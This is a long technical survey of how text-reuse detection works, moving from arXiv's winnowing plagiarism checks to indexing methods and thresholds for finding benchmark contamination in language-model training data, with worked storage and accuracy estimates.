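- Two people write an article together, and each later reuses a paragraph of it with new co-authors. The two later articles share text but no authors.
- Ada's new article seems to copy from Ben, but Ben had copied from an older article of Ada's. If the older article is not on arXiv, the data make Ada look guilty.
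- Two authors take the same passage from a third source that is not in the collection. They may both have quoted it properly.
- An author reuses a figure from another article's PDF file, and the software brings along some of the text that surrounded it. The text is invisible on the page, but the program that extracts text from the PDF finds it.
- Large experimental collaborations print author lists so long that they can pass for reused prose. Citron and Ginsparg left these collaborations out of their analysis.

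Incomplete author records caused a related problem in 2006. Members of a collaboration often reuse its text in conference papers under their own names, but arXiv's records may list only one or two people for the whole team. Sorokina and colleagues therefore compiled a list of common collaborations and treated each collaboration's name as an additional author.

In each of these errors, the hashing correctly finds words that the two files share, but someone draws the wrong conclusion about who wrote them. A longer n-gram or a better hash function would therefore do little to prevent these errors.

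### Nobody measured the accuracy

Neither study gives a precision or recall for the pipeline, but Sorokina and colleagues checked the first 20 of their 677 pairs by hand and judged 16 to be clear plagiarism. The other four were false alarms. One came from two spellings of the same author's name, and another from two articles that quoted the same passage by Einstein. In the third pair, the program had failed to separate out the references. The fourth pair was the proceedings of two workshops that both included the same article.

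The precision for most of the list could well be lower than 80%. Physics Today (2007) reported that the pairs behind that figure were among those with the highest overlap. Of the 677 pairs, 535 had only four to six matching sentences, and such short overlaps are easier to explain innocently.

Citron and Ginsparg write that their safeguards against false positives "have proven reliable", but give no error rate. They did not benchmark the method against others, explaining that parts of it were specific to arXiv.

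In *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2021) searched 4.2 million papers using a different method from winnowing. It compares all the 8-word n-grams in two documents and joins matches that lie close together. They first tested it on 10,000 document pairs from a plagiarism-detection competition and measured a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.46. For passages that someone had summarised, recall was only 0.1.

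These figures don't apply to arXiv's pipeline, because it uses a different method and much of the copying in the test was deliberately disguised. They do show that a search by word sequences can miss more than half of the reused text even when nearly all the matches it reports are correct. Precision here measures only whether text was reused, not whether the reuse was improper. Gienapp and colleagues then found 91 million matches in real papers, and most were innocent, including licences and statements of who contributed what.

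### What arXiv searches now

The winnowing search covers only arXiv. An article copied from Wikipedia or a printed book would get no note unless the same text was also in another arXiv article.

arXiv later added a second check for outside sources. Its operations manager told Price (2016) that staff were running some submissions through iThenticate, a commercial plagiarism checker with a much larger database. They put the submission on hold, read a report that highlighted the overlapping passages and linked to their sources, and then decided whether to accept the article. At that time this was a pilot that covered only a subset of submissions.

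arXiv still adds overlap notes and still sorts them by shared authorship and citation. It describes its threshold in words instead of numbers: an overlap with other people's work must include at least several consecutive sentences, and an overlap with an author's own work must be larger. Articles that their authors label as reviews, theses or conference proceedings get no note for overlap with their source articles. Authors can also declare an overlap with their own earlier work in advance, or appeal against a note. arXiv tells them that a note is a factual statement about shared text and does not suggest misconduct.

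arXiv's newer screening tools are mostly for a problem other than copying. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses an algorithm to find papers with unchecked output from language models, such as references to articles that don't exist. According to Ranjit Singh (2025), Ginsparg has also been building prototype detectors. One sign they check for is traces of machine translation, which can reveal pasted paragraphs. Winnowing would probably miss such a paragraph, because a translation is unlikely to preserve runs of seven words from any English source.

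### What carries over to web text

Fingerprinting works the same way on web text as on articles. But most of the safeguards that make arXiv's results usable depend on documents being long and having known authors, and neither is reliably true of a web corpus.

arXiv's thresholds are too high for finding test items. A 30-word test item contains 24 7-grams, of which winnowing keeps about seven. Even an exact copy would fall far short of the 20 shared fingerprints that arXiv's method requires for two unrelated articles, and it would also fail the 2006 rule of four matching sentences. A search for test items therefore has to treat one or two matching sentences as possible copying, which lets in more coincidental matches. A search for a whole copyrighted book could keep a high threshold, but it would miss short excerpts.

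Another difficulty is that few web pages have author records comparable to arXiv's. arXiv uses its author records to distinguish self-copying from other copying and to decide which phrases count as common. A website's address is a poor substitute because thousands of unrelated people may post on one forum, and one person may publish the same text on several sites.

The rule about common 7-grams could do the most damage. Suppose a search applies it by website, and a 30-word question has spread to five unrelated sites. All 24 of its 7-grams count as common, so the rule deletes the entire question from the index and the search finds nothing. If the question had leaked to only one site, the search would have found it. The rule thus removes the most widely copied items, which a model is also most likely to have memorised, because Wei and colleagues found that memorisation grows with the number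 of copies. A test item also has no other passages that could reveal the copying, whereas Citron and Ginsparg note that a copied article usually contains other copied passages.

Abandoning the rule altogether would bring back the false alarms. The words "which of the following statements is true" form a 7-gram that must occur on many pages unrelated to any particular benchmark. A better approach may be to keep common 7-grams in the index and check the words around each match. The neighbouring 7-grams will match if the page contains the whole question, however many other pages also contain it, but not if the page shares only the stock opening. On arXiv, keeping the common 7-grams would have made the index only about 4% larger, although the increase could be greater on the web, where boilerplate is more common.

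This check would still not recognise a long standard text, such as a licence, because all of its 7-grams match together. This matters little for test items, which seldom include such text, but more for books, whose copyright pages use much the same wording.

Some matches that are false positives for arXiv are correct results when the search is for text in a model's training data. Who copied from whom matters for plagiarism, but not for whether a text is in the corpus. For example, if a benchmark takes a question from a website and the training corpus includes that website, the question is in the corpus even though nobody leaked it. If the page also gives the answer, a model trained on the page could have learned the answer just as it would from a leak.

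A shared source still causes false alarms when it supplies only part of a test item. A reading test may print a paragraph from an encyclopedia and ask a new question about it. The encyclopedia article will match many sentences of the paragraph, enough to exceed even arXiv's thresholds, but it won't contain the question or its answer.

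## Preparing the text and choosing which side to index

Winnowing's guarantee applies only to the cleaned text, so a search can miss a copied question if the two versions have different words after cleaning.

### How cleaning can destroy every match

Suppose a benchmark file stores a question in LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use, and a web page shows the same question in ordinary characters. A plausible cleaning routine converts the text to lower case, turns the raised ² into a plain 2, and deletes all punctuation and symbols:

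| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark file | What is the least value of `$x^2-6x+11$` for real x? | what is the least value of x26x11 for real x |
| Web page | What is the least value of x² − 6x + 11 for real x? | what is the least value of x2 6x 11 for real x |

With k = 7 words, the cleaned benchmark question has four n-grams. All four contain "x26x11", which does not occur in the web version, so the two texts share no 7-grams. The same routine cleaned both texts, but only the web page had spaces around the minus and plus signs.

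Replacing symbols with spaces would still leave "x 2 6x 11" in one text and "x2 6x 11" in the other. If the routine also separates letters from digits, both formulas become "x 2 6 x 11" and all the n-grams match. This still fails when one source writes a fraction as "1/2" and the other as `\frac{1}{2}`, because the second leaves behind the word "frac".

Another option is to leave formulas out, as Sorokina and colleagues mostly did for arXiv. Without the formula and the single letter x, both versions become "what is the least value of for real", as does the same question about any other formula. Losing that distinction was acceptable in a search for copied prose, but many mathematics benchmarks contain questions that differ mainly in their numbers.

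### Other choices in cleaning

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, often has several codes for what looks like the same text. Its NFKC conversion replaces many variants, such as raised digits and the joined letters "ﬁ", with plain characters, but it does not turn curly apostrophes into straight ones. A routine that deletes only straight apostrophes will therefore produce "dont" from one copy and leave "don’t" in another.

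Some searches do not clean the text first. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, describe a search engine that compares raw bytes, so a difference in capitalization prevents a match. They acknowledge that it may miss copies with minor differences.

Code needs its own rules. Programmers indent the same lines by different amounts, so Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, normalise spaces before matching. Deleting symbols is riskier in code than in prose, because "a[i] + b" and "a(i) − b" would both become "a i b". The developers of StarCoder, a model that writes code, built a search index of its training data that ignores capitalisation and converts accented letters to plain ones (*StarCoder*, 2023).

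Web pages also have to be converted from HTML into text, and the choice of converter changes what a model reads. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran different converters on the same 10,000 archive files. Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion tokens of English, and Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion. Their own pipeline then deletes individual low-quality lines, which creates new n-grams wherever the remaining lines meet. A search should therefore use the fully processed text, because a match in the original web page may involve words that the model never saw.

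An n-gram of tokens also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) needed a second index of the Pile to study models with a different tokenizer. N-grams of words avoid this problem, but some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, do not put spaces between words. N-grams of characters work for any language. In the Pile, eight words correspond to about 52 characters, according to Marone and Van Durme.

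Mistakes in cleaning are hard to notice, because a search that misses matches can look the same as a search of an uncontaminated corpus. A simple check is to insert a few test items, in the forms they take on the web, into a sample of corpus files and see whether the search finds them. Reading the cleaned text also helps. *K2-Horizon* reports that a tool written to display random documents from its corpus revealed many faults in the data processing.

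### If the queries are known, index the test set

A developer checking for benchmark leaks already has all the test items, so the program can store the hashes of every n-gram in them and then read through the corpus one document at a time. It cleans each document the same way as the test items, hashes all its n-grams, looks them up among the stored hashes and records any matches. It doesn't need to store anything about documents without a match. Several computers can each process part of the corpus and then merge their results.

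An index of 100,000 test items with 100 words each is small, with 9.4 million 7-grams that take about 75 MB at eight bytes per hash. Winnowing would reduce this to about 21 MB, too small a saving to matter in practice, and the search could then miss shared runs of 7 to 11 words. The search finds all of these runs if it keeps every hash from both the test items and the training data.

However, each new benchmark requires another pass through the whole corpus. A developer can make fewer passes by checking many benchmarks together.

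Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, used this design to check a corpus of 211 billion tokens, which they had assembled mainly from public-domain and openly licensed text. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Clean the benchmark text with NFKC, convert it to lower case, split it into tokens and remove stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").
2. Form n-grams of k = 13 tokens, filtering out boilerplate such as exam instructions.
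3. Remove every n-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training split, the part of a benchmark published for training models.
4. Clean and hash every corpus document in exactly the same way, and compare the hashes.
5. Flag a document if at least three different n-grams match and they make up at least 0.1% of the document's distinct n-grams.

These rules reduce false alarms but make some leaks impossible to find. A question with fewer than 13 tokens left after step 1 has no n-grams. One with 13 or 14 tokens has only one or two n-grams, so a page that contains just that question can't reach three matches. The scan flagged only five documents for PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, and 17 for ARC, a set of school science questions. This may be partly because many of the questions are short.

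The 0.1% rule can miss a longer item in a long document. A question with 30 remaining tokens has 18 n-grams. In a document with 20,000 distinct n-grams, a complete copy of that question makes up 0.09% of them, so the rule classes the document as clean unless it also contains other test items.

Step 3 makes sense because developers may legitimately train on the training split. But if a test question also appears in that split by mistake, the scan ignores every copy of it.

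The scan covered 345,697,271 documents and flagged 0.14% of them. Most matches were with two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval (341,554 documents) and MBPP (303,558). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these are often common code snippets. The counts support this, since HumanEval has only 164 tasks and each matched more than 2,000 documents on average. Removing stop words may have added to the overlap. Typical lists include "for", "if", "in" and "not", which are also Python keywords, so different programs can look more alike without them.

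To see whether the overlaps affected scores, the researchers removed every test item with at least one matching n-gram. This reduced MBPP from 500 items to 331, but their model's score stayed at 0.38. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.54 after they removed 84 of 1,319 items. The published comparison does not include HumanEval, which had the most flagged documents.

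*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) indexed test items the same way, with n-grams of 8 to 13 units, before training a model to test the effect of contamination. It flagged 34,969 of about 155 million English documents. But its software counts a matching n-gram as a sign of contamination only if the n-gram occurs fewer than ten times in the corpus. Like the arXiv rule about common phrases, this leaves the most widely copied test items unflagged.

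### If the queries come later, index the corpus

A rightsholder may ask about a book years after a model was trained, and a user may want to check a paragraph a model has just written. The corpus owner could collect such requests and answer them all in one pass over the corpus, but answering them quickly requires an index of the corpus itself. Storage matters for such an index, and winnowing can reduce it.

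No one appears to have published the size of a winnowed index for a modern training corpus, but arXiv's figures allow a rough estimate. The corpus for four of the *K2-Horizon* models has 22 trillion tokens.

- At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, this is 16.5 trillion words.
- With arXiv's settings (k = 7 words, t = 12 words), winnowing keeps 2/7 of the hashes, or about 4.7 trillion.
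- Citron and Ginsparg needed 12 GB for 1.6 billion hashes, or 7.5 bytes each. At that rate, the index would take about 35 TB. Keeping every hash would take about 124 TB.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more, because the corpus includes code and many languages. The assumed storage per hash is also optimistic. A 64-bit hash takes eight bytes, and a number that identifies one document among billions takes about five more, which would bring the total to 61 TB. Sorting the hashes and storing only the difference between each hash and the next would reduce the eight bytes to about three and the total to about 38 TB. This is too large for an ordinary server's memory but feasible on disks.

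### Chance collisions

The number of bits in a hash determines how often unrelated n-grams get the same hash. If hashes are effectively random, the expected number of chance matches is the number of query hashes times the number of stored hashes, divided by the number of possible hash values.

There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible 64-bit hashes. The collection of 100,000 test items above has roughly ten million query hashes. Comparing them with 4.7 × 10¹² training-data hashes would produce two or three matches by chance (10⁷ × 4.7 × 10¹² / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.6). A reader could identify these by looking at the matched text.

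A 32-bit hash has only 4.3 billion possible values. An index of 4.7 trillion entries would be useless with hashes this short, because each value would appear about 1,100 times on average and practically every query hash would match more than a thousand unrelated passages.

When the program indexes the test set and reads through the corpus, it compares all 16.5 trillion corpus hashes instead of the winnowed 4.7 trillion, so by the same calculation the expected number of chance matches rises to about nine.

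### When a fixed interval beats winnowing

If every query keeps all its hashes, the index can be more compact than one built by winnowing. It could keep every sixth 7-gram of each document, counting from the start. Any run of 12 shared words contains six consecutive 7-grams. The index has kept one of those six, and the query looks up all of them, so a match is certain.

Indexing every sixth hash gives the same guarantee as winnowing but keeps 1/6 of the hashes instead of 2/7, which would reduce the estimated index from 35 TB to about 21 TB. Fixed intervals work here because the query includes every position, but they fail when both sides use them.

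The smaller index is less likely to find shared runs that are too short for the guarantee. For a nine-word run, the chance is 50%, compared with 71% for winnowing. Winnowing also remains useful for comparing the documents in an index with one another, as Citron and Ginsparg did.

### Indexes that find every exact match

A suffix array makes it possible to find a run of any length. It lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of what follows. For "to be or not to be", with positions numbered from 0, the order is:

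- 5: be
- 1: be or not to be
- 3: not to be
- 2: or not to be
- 4: to be
- 0: to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. A program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches. Here "to be" begins the last two lines, so it occurs twice, at positions 4 and 0.

Liu and colleagues' Infini-gram uses a suffix array of tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. Infini-gram can then count any n-gram in less than 20 milliseconds on average, and it can also show the documents that contain it. At seven bytes per token, an index of 22 trillion tokens would need about 154 TB.

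Infini-gram mini, the byte-based system of Xu and colleagues, saves space with an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. The FM-index stores a compressed, rearranged copy of the text and only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array, and the system computes the rest when needed. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of text in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine.

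At arXiv's average of 5.5 bytes per word, the 22-trillion-token corpus would be about 91 TB of text, so this index would take about 40 TB. That is close to the estimate for winnowing, but this index also finds exact matches of any length and can reproduce the text around them. Size alone is therefore little reason to choose winnowing for finding runs as short as 12 words. Winnowing would take much less space if it only had to find longer passages. With k = 7 and a guarantee length of 50 words, it would keep only 2/45 of the hashes, or about 5.5 TB.

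The compressed index is also slow. Counting a string of ten characters or fewer took up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters took 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. Even at 0.4 seconds each, ten million queries run one after another would take 46 days. That is fine for checking a few passages, but for a large set of benchmarks it is usually better to index the test items.

### Bloom filters

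A program can use a Bloom filter to check whether an n-gram is probably in a collection without storing the n-gram or its full hash. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program computes several hashes and sets the bit that each one points to to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the corresponding bits. If any is 0, the n-gram is definitely absent. If all are 1, it is probably present, though other n-grams may have set those bits.

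Marone and Van Durme built such a filter for the Pile. It takes 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the data. They stored only the n-grams of k = 50 characters that begin at every 50th character, but they check every position in a query. This is the fixed-interval method again, and it always finds any shared run of at least 99 characters. They chose 50 partly because shorter n-grams recur too often. In a large sample of the Pile, 79% of 10-character n-grams also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% at 25 characters and 1.6% at 50.

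The filter wrongly reports a match for about one in 1,000 absent n-grams. Ten million lookups could therefore produce around 10,000 false matches, far more than with 64-bit hashes. Reducing the rate to one in 10,000 would increase the filter's size from 27 GB to about 36 GB. A better safeguard is to look for several matches in a row, spaced exactly 50 characters apart, since the chance of two consecutive false matches is only about one in a million. When the researchers checked newspaper articles written after the Pile was compiled, they found isolated matches but no such chains. One isolated match was real but coincidental, because the articles and the Pile both contained the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center".

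A Bloom filter cannot show where a match came from, so nobody can read the surrounding text to judge it. This is a serious disadvantage when checking whether a test item leaked. But it also means a company could publish a filter without publishing its training data, which would let rightsholders make a first check themselves. The StarCoder developers use both a filter and a full search index. Their code editor extension checks a model's output against a 26 GB filter, and users can then look up any matches in the index. According to *StarCoder*, the quick check does not exclude generic code.

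### Why MinHash misses short items

Developers often use MinHash to remove duplicate documents from a corpus, and Marone and Van Durme note that the builders of GPT-3 did so. MinHash estimates the overall similarity of two documents, which is a different task from finding a test item in a document. It applies many hash functions to all the n-grams in each document and keeps the smallest value from each function. The share of these values that two documents have in common estimates their similarity, defined as the number of different n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together.

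A 100-word test item has 94 n-grams of k = 7 words, and a 5,000-word web page has 4,994. Even if the page contains the entire item, their similarity is only 94/4,994, or about 2%, so a program that looks for pairs with a similarity of, say, 80% will not report them. Winnowing would find the item because it keeps hashes from every part of the page.

The table compares the methods. The sizes are estimates for the 22-trillion-token corpus, except where stated.

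| Method | Certain to find | Main drawback | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the test set, k = 7 words | Shared runs of 7 words | New queries need another pass through the corpus | 75 MB for 100,000 items |
| Winnowed corpus, k = 7, t = 12 words | Shared runs of 12 words | May miss shorter runs | 35 TB |
| Every sixth 7-gram of the corpus | Shared runs of 12 words | Queries must keep every hash | 21 TB |
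| Suffix array | Any exact run of tokens | Large, and tied to one tokenizer | 154 TB |
| FM-index | Any exact string | Slow for many queries | 40 TB |
| Bloom filter, k = 50 characters | Shared runs of 99 characters | Cannot show the matching document | About 3 TB |
| MinHash with 128 values | Nothing shorter than a whole document | Misses short items in long pages | About 1 KB per document |

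## Deciding when a test item counts as contaminated

A search lists the runs of words that a test item shares with documents in the corpus. Someone must then decide how much overlap makes the item contaminated. Developers have used very different thresholds, so their contamination figures are often not comparable.

A made-up 40-word item shows how much the rules differ. One page in the corpus contains words 1 to 12, an unrelated page contains words 20 to 29, and no other document shares more than a few consecutive words with the item.

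### The same item under seven rules

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI counted a test item as dirty if it shared any run of N words with the training data. It set N between 8 and 13 for each benchmark, based on the length of the benchmark's shortest items. Earlier, when it tried to delete test items from the corpus, it used 13-word runs for every benchmark and ignored any run that occurred in more than ten documents, because most of these were boilerplate or well-known phrases. Like arXiv's rule about common 7-grams, this can leave a widely copied test item undetected, so that it stays in the corpus.

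*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods later developers used. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the corpus. For Llama 2, Meta looked for shared runs of at least 10 tokens, allowing up to four mismatched tokens in each, and calculated the share of the item's tokens that lay inside these runs. It classed an item as clean if that share was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each item and searched for them.

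Singh and colleagues add their own rule, longest match, which divides the length of the longest shared run by the length of the item and ignores every other match. Xu and colleagues, who built Infini-gram mini, check whether the 50-character string starting at each word of the item occurs in the corpus. They call the item dirty if at least 80% of these strings occur, suspicious if 20% to 80% do, and clean otherwise.

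The table applies these rules to the 40-word item, with each word counted as one token and an assumed average of 4.5 letters per word.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with N = 13 words | No shared run of 13 words | Clean |
| PaLM | 8 of 33 8-grams match (24%) | Clean |
| Llama 2, runs of 10 or more | 22 of 40 words covered (55%) | Between clean and dirty |
| GPT-4 | 33% chance that a sample matches if spaces count as characters, 11% if they don't | Probably clean |
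| Infini-gram mini | About 4 of 31 strings match (13%) | Clean |
| Longest match | 12 of 40 words (30%) | Depends on the threshold |
| Winnowing, k = 7 and t = 12 words | Certain to find words 1 to 12 | None without a further rule |

The GPT-3 rule would mark the item dirty if the first page also contained word 13, or if the benchmark had shorter items and N were, say, 10. The Llama 2 figure is the highest because it adds up the two fragments, although no page contains both.

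Winnowing only locates matches. Under the random-hash model, it has a 77% chance of finding the ten-word run if both sides are winnowed and an 86% chance if the query keeps every hash. If it missed that run, the item's coverage would drop from 55% to 30%. After each match, the program has to compare the two texts word by word to find where the shared run begins and ends before it can apply one of the other rules.

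Whether the item has leaked depends on which words match. Words 1 to 12 might be a stock opening that hundreds of questions share, or they might describe the set-up of a particular puzzle on a page that then explains the solution in different words. No threshold on the number of matching words can separate these two cases, because the number is the same in both.

### What Infini-gram mini finds in web text

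Xu and colleagues applied their rule to up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for eight of those benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is an open training corpus that its builders filtered from about a decade of web crawls. The last two columns show results for unfiltered crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
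|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
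| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Some of the zeros are trivial because the AIME 2024 problems did not exist when the builders of the Pile and DCLM-baseline collected their text. The 10% in the January crawl is three problems out of 30. The changes from one month to the next are more informative. The rate for SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33.0%, while the rate for GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%, so a developer can't check one crawl and assume that the next is similar.

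For most benchmarks, Xu and colleagues searched only for the question, then had a language model judge whether the matching documents also contained the answer. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 2.1% appeared with the answer worded differently. A further 10.9% appeared without the answer, and 1% were false positives from unrelated documents. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% of the dirty items appeared without the answer.

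These shares are harder to interpret for reading tests, because the search looked for the passage in those tests instead of the question. By the published rates, passages from SQuAD and a similar benchmark, CoQA, make up about 29% of all dirty items in DCLM-baseline. Yet the judge placed only about 17% of dirty items outside the category "question and answer appear". Either many web pages reproduce these passages together with the benchmark's questions, or the judge sometimes treated a passage as the question. The low false-positive rate also applies only to items above the 80% line, so it does not measure how many real leaks fall below that line.

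A contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing both the matching rule and how much of the data was searched. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports much lower rates for the same family of data, with only 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items and 0.64% of MMLU items sharing a 13-word run with DCLM text. A single 13-word match is usually easier to reach than a match on 80% of an item, so one would expect this rule to give higher rates. The rates are lower partly because they come from a sample of at most a million documents, while the full DCLM source had 630 million.

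### A rule for deleting documents

The developers of *K2-Horizon* needed a rule that a program could apply to trillions of tokens before training. They adapted an open-source tool from the Allen Institute for AI and raised the minimum match for questions, which the program then extends and scores, from 5 tokens to 8. Three features of the scoring make it less crude than a count of matching words:

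- Rare n-grams count for more than common ones.
- A short item has to match more closely than a long one.
- The program treats the question, the answer and any reading passage as separate parts, so copying the question alone earns a lower score than copying all the parts.

GPT-3's developers ignored common phrases. Giving them less weight is less drastic, because a document that contains the whole item can still score highly. The program would almost certainly keep the 40-word item, because it scores each document separately and the page with more of the item contains only 12 of the 40 words. That page's score would be far below the 0.85 required for deletion.

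The exact threshold for deletion seems to have mattered little. The developers removed 197,149 matches, where a match is one test item found in one document. About 172,000 of these scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for 84.6% of the matches.

The number of matches per document is a clue to how the items got into the corpus. The 3,826 matches with Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, are spread over 3,730 documents, so nearly every document contains a single problem. The 565 matches with a test of causal judgement come from 32 documents, about 18 items each. Those documents are probably copies of part of the benchmark, since a page is unlikely to contain 18 items from one test by coincidence. Such copies are the easiest kind of match to recognise by reading.

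In the worst data source, 0.026% of documents reached the threshold. This is a share of documents, not test items, so a corpus with very few contaminated documents can still contain a large part of a benchmark. MMLU's standard test set has about 14,000 questions, so its 117,227 matches average roughly eight documents per question.

The rule also shows that whether an item counts as contaminated depends on how the verdict will be used. Flagging too much does little harm when a developer is deleting training documents. But excluding clean items from a benchmark changes the score, and readers of the results can't tell that those items were clean.

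### Matches that give nothing away

Reading tests produce the largest groups of misleading matches. The scan for GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading benchmarks. The developers inspected some of these items and in each case found the source passage in the training data, but not the questions or answers. Having seen the passage before gives the model little advantage, since it receives the passage during the test anyway. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes the same situation with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In that study, 11.25% of items shared a 13-word run with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, but the matches were in the passages and could not reveal the answers.

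Quotations cause similar errors in other kinds of test. GPT-3's developers flagged a quarter of the items in a German–English translation benchmark. The matches were in one language only, mostly snippets about events in the news, so a model could learn a sentence from the matching page but not its translation.

Many benchmarks also build their questions from templates or everyday phrases. Singh and colleagues give the examples "is to the left of the red ball" and "to make every square inch of the", the second of which comes from a math problem. Math problems are especially prone to false matches because they often describe ordinary things like shopping, gardens and floor tiles. A rule that adds up all matches can find enough of these phrases on unrelated pages to make a new question look contaminated.

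Very short items can match in full by accident. Xu and colleagues found a commonsense benchmark question, "Where do you buy vegetables?", in a web page's list of unrelated example sentences, which is a 100% match under any percentage rule.

If the unit of comparison is too short, almost everything matches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, by Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), reports that they first compared training examples with their test sets by runs of four characters. This rule removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows, and they replaced it with runs of three words. Four-character runs such as "tion" and "with" occur in nearly any English paragraph.

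The program can expose most of these errors by recording where in the item the match lies. Matches in the passage, the question and the answer are different findings, but a single percentage for the whole item doesn't distinguish them. In a reading test with a 200-word passage and a 15-word question, a complete copy of the passage alone covers 93% of the item, so the item counts as dirty under Llama 2's cut-off. If only the question and answer leaked, the match would cover less than 10% and the item would count as clean.

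### Testing the rules against scores

Nobody has a list of truly contaminated items to check the rules against, so Singh and colleagues judged each rule by how the model's score changes when the items it flags are left out. If those items gave the model an unfair advantage, the score should drop. They call this method ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method).

The estimated performance gain is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that a contamination rule classifies as clean. Suppose a rule flags 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. If the model answers 80% of the flagged items and 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 66% overall, so the estimated gain is 66 − 60 = 6 percentage points. This is smaller than the 20-point gap between the two groups because only 30% of the items were flagged.

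Singh and colleagues compute a z-score by dividing this gain by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 0.474 and N is 700, so the standard error is 1.8 points and the z-score is about 3.4. For each model and benchmark, they choose the contamination threshold that gives the highest z-score.

The tests compared four rules: the share of matching n-grams, as used for PaLM; the share of tokens inside a match, as used for GPT-3; the same share with mismatches allowed, as used for Llama 2; and the longest match. They covered 91 model-benchmark pairs, from 13 benchmarks and seven models, and used each model series' training data. Four of the models came from Meta's first Llama series and three from the open Pythia series.

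The longest-match rule showed a significant gain in 54 of these pairs, against 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was the only rule to show one on GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems) and MBPP, probably because it does not add up stray phrases from different pages. It did worse than the others on HellaSwag and PIQA, where the evaluation compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Any familiar phrase in the correct answer can raise that answer's probability, and Singh and colleagues doubt whether this should count as contamination.

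The best thresholds for longest match were low, from 5% to 23% of an item's tokens. The 40-word item, at 30%, would count as contaminated by this standard, but it would probably count as clean under three of the older rules.

Raising the minimum match length above 8 tokens caused misses on nearly every benchmark. When PIQA items were scored by their share of matching n-grams, 67.9% had some match with a minimum of 8 tokens but only 33.8% with a minimum of 10, and the additional items found at 8 also contributed to the estimated gain. Requiring a match to occur several times in the corpus caused misses too. Allowing up to five mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because it raised the scores of most items and hardly changed their order. Only substitutions were allowed, so an inserted or deleted word still ended a match.

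Eight tokens are about six English words, which is too short a run for winnowing to find with k = 7 words. A guarantee length of 12 words corresponds to about 16 tokens. If the result about short matches is right, arXiv's settings are too coarse for test items, even before any hashes are dropped. Singh and colleagues did not try fewer than 8 tokens, so their results don't show that 8 is the best value. The results also don't show whether ignoring very common n-grams helps, because the minimum count they tested excludes rare ones.

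Some matches had no visible effect. For COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the rules flagged up to about 50% of items, but no model showed a significant gain under any rule. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of items for the Pythia models, again without a measurable gain.

At the other extreme, the estimated gain for the largest Llama model was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers have underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too many relevant matches or included too many irrelevant ones.

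### Easier items can look contaminated

The estimated gain is only a correlation, because flagged items may be easier than the rest. Common wording is more likely to appear in a corpus, and questions that use it may also be easier to answer.

GPT-3's developers scanned PIQA for contamination and flagged 29% of its items. Without those items, the model's score fell by 3 percentage points. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the flagged items were easier. In a test of reversing words, the flagged items were often palindromes such as "kayak", which need no reversing. Removing them made the test harder and gave the false impression that contamination had raised the score.

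The low thresholds in ConTAM make this explanation more plausible. The best threshold for MMLU was around 8% to 12%. In a question of 100 tokens, 8% is a run of eight tokens, or about six words, which may be just a common phrase. Choosing the threshold with the highest z-score adds to the risk, since a search over many thresholds will sometimes find a large difference by chance.

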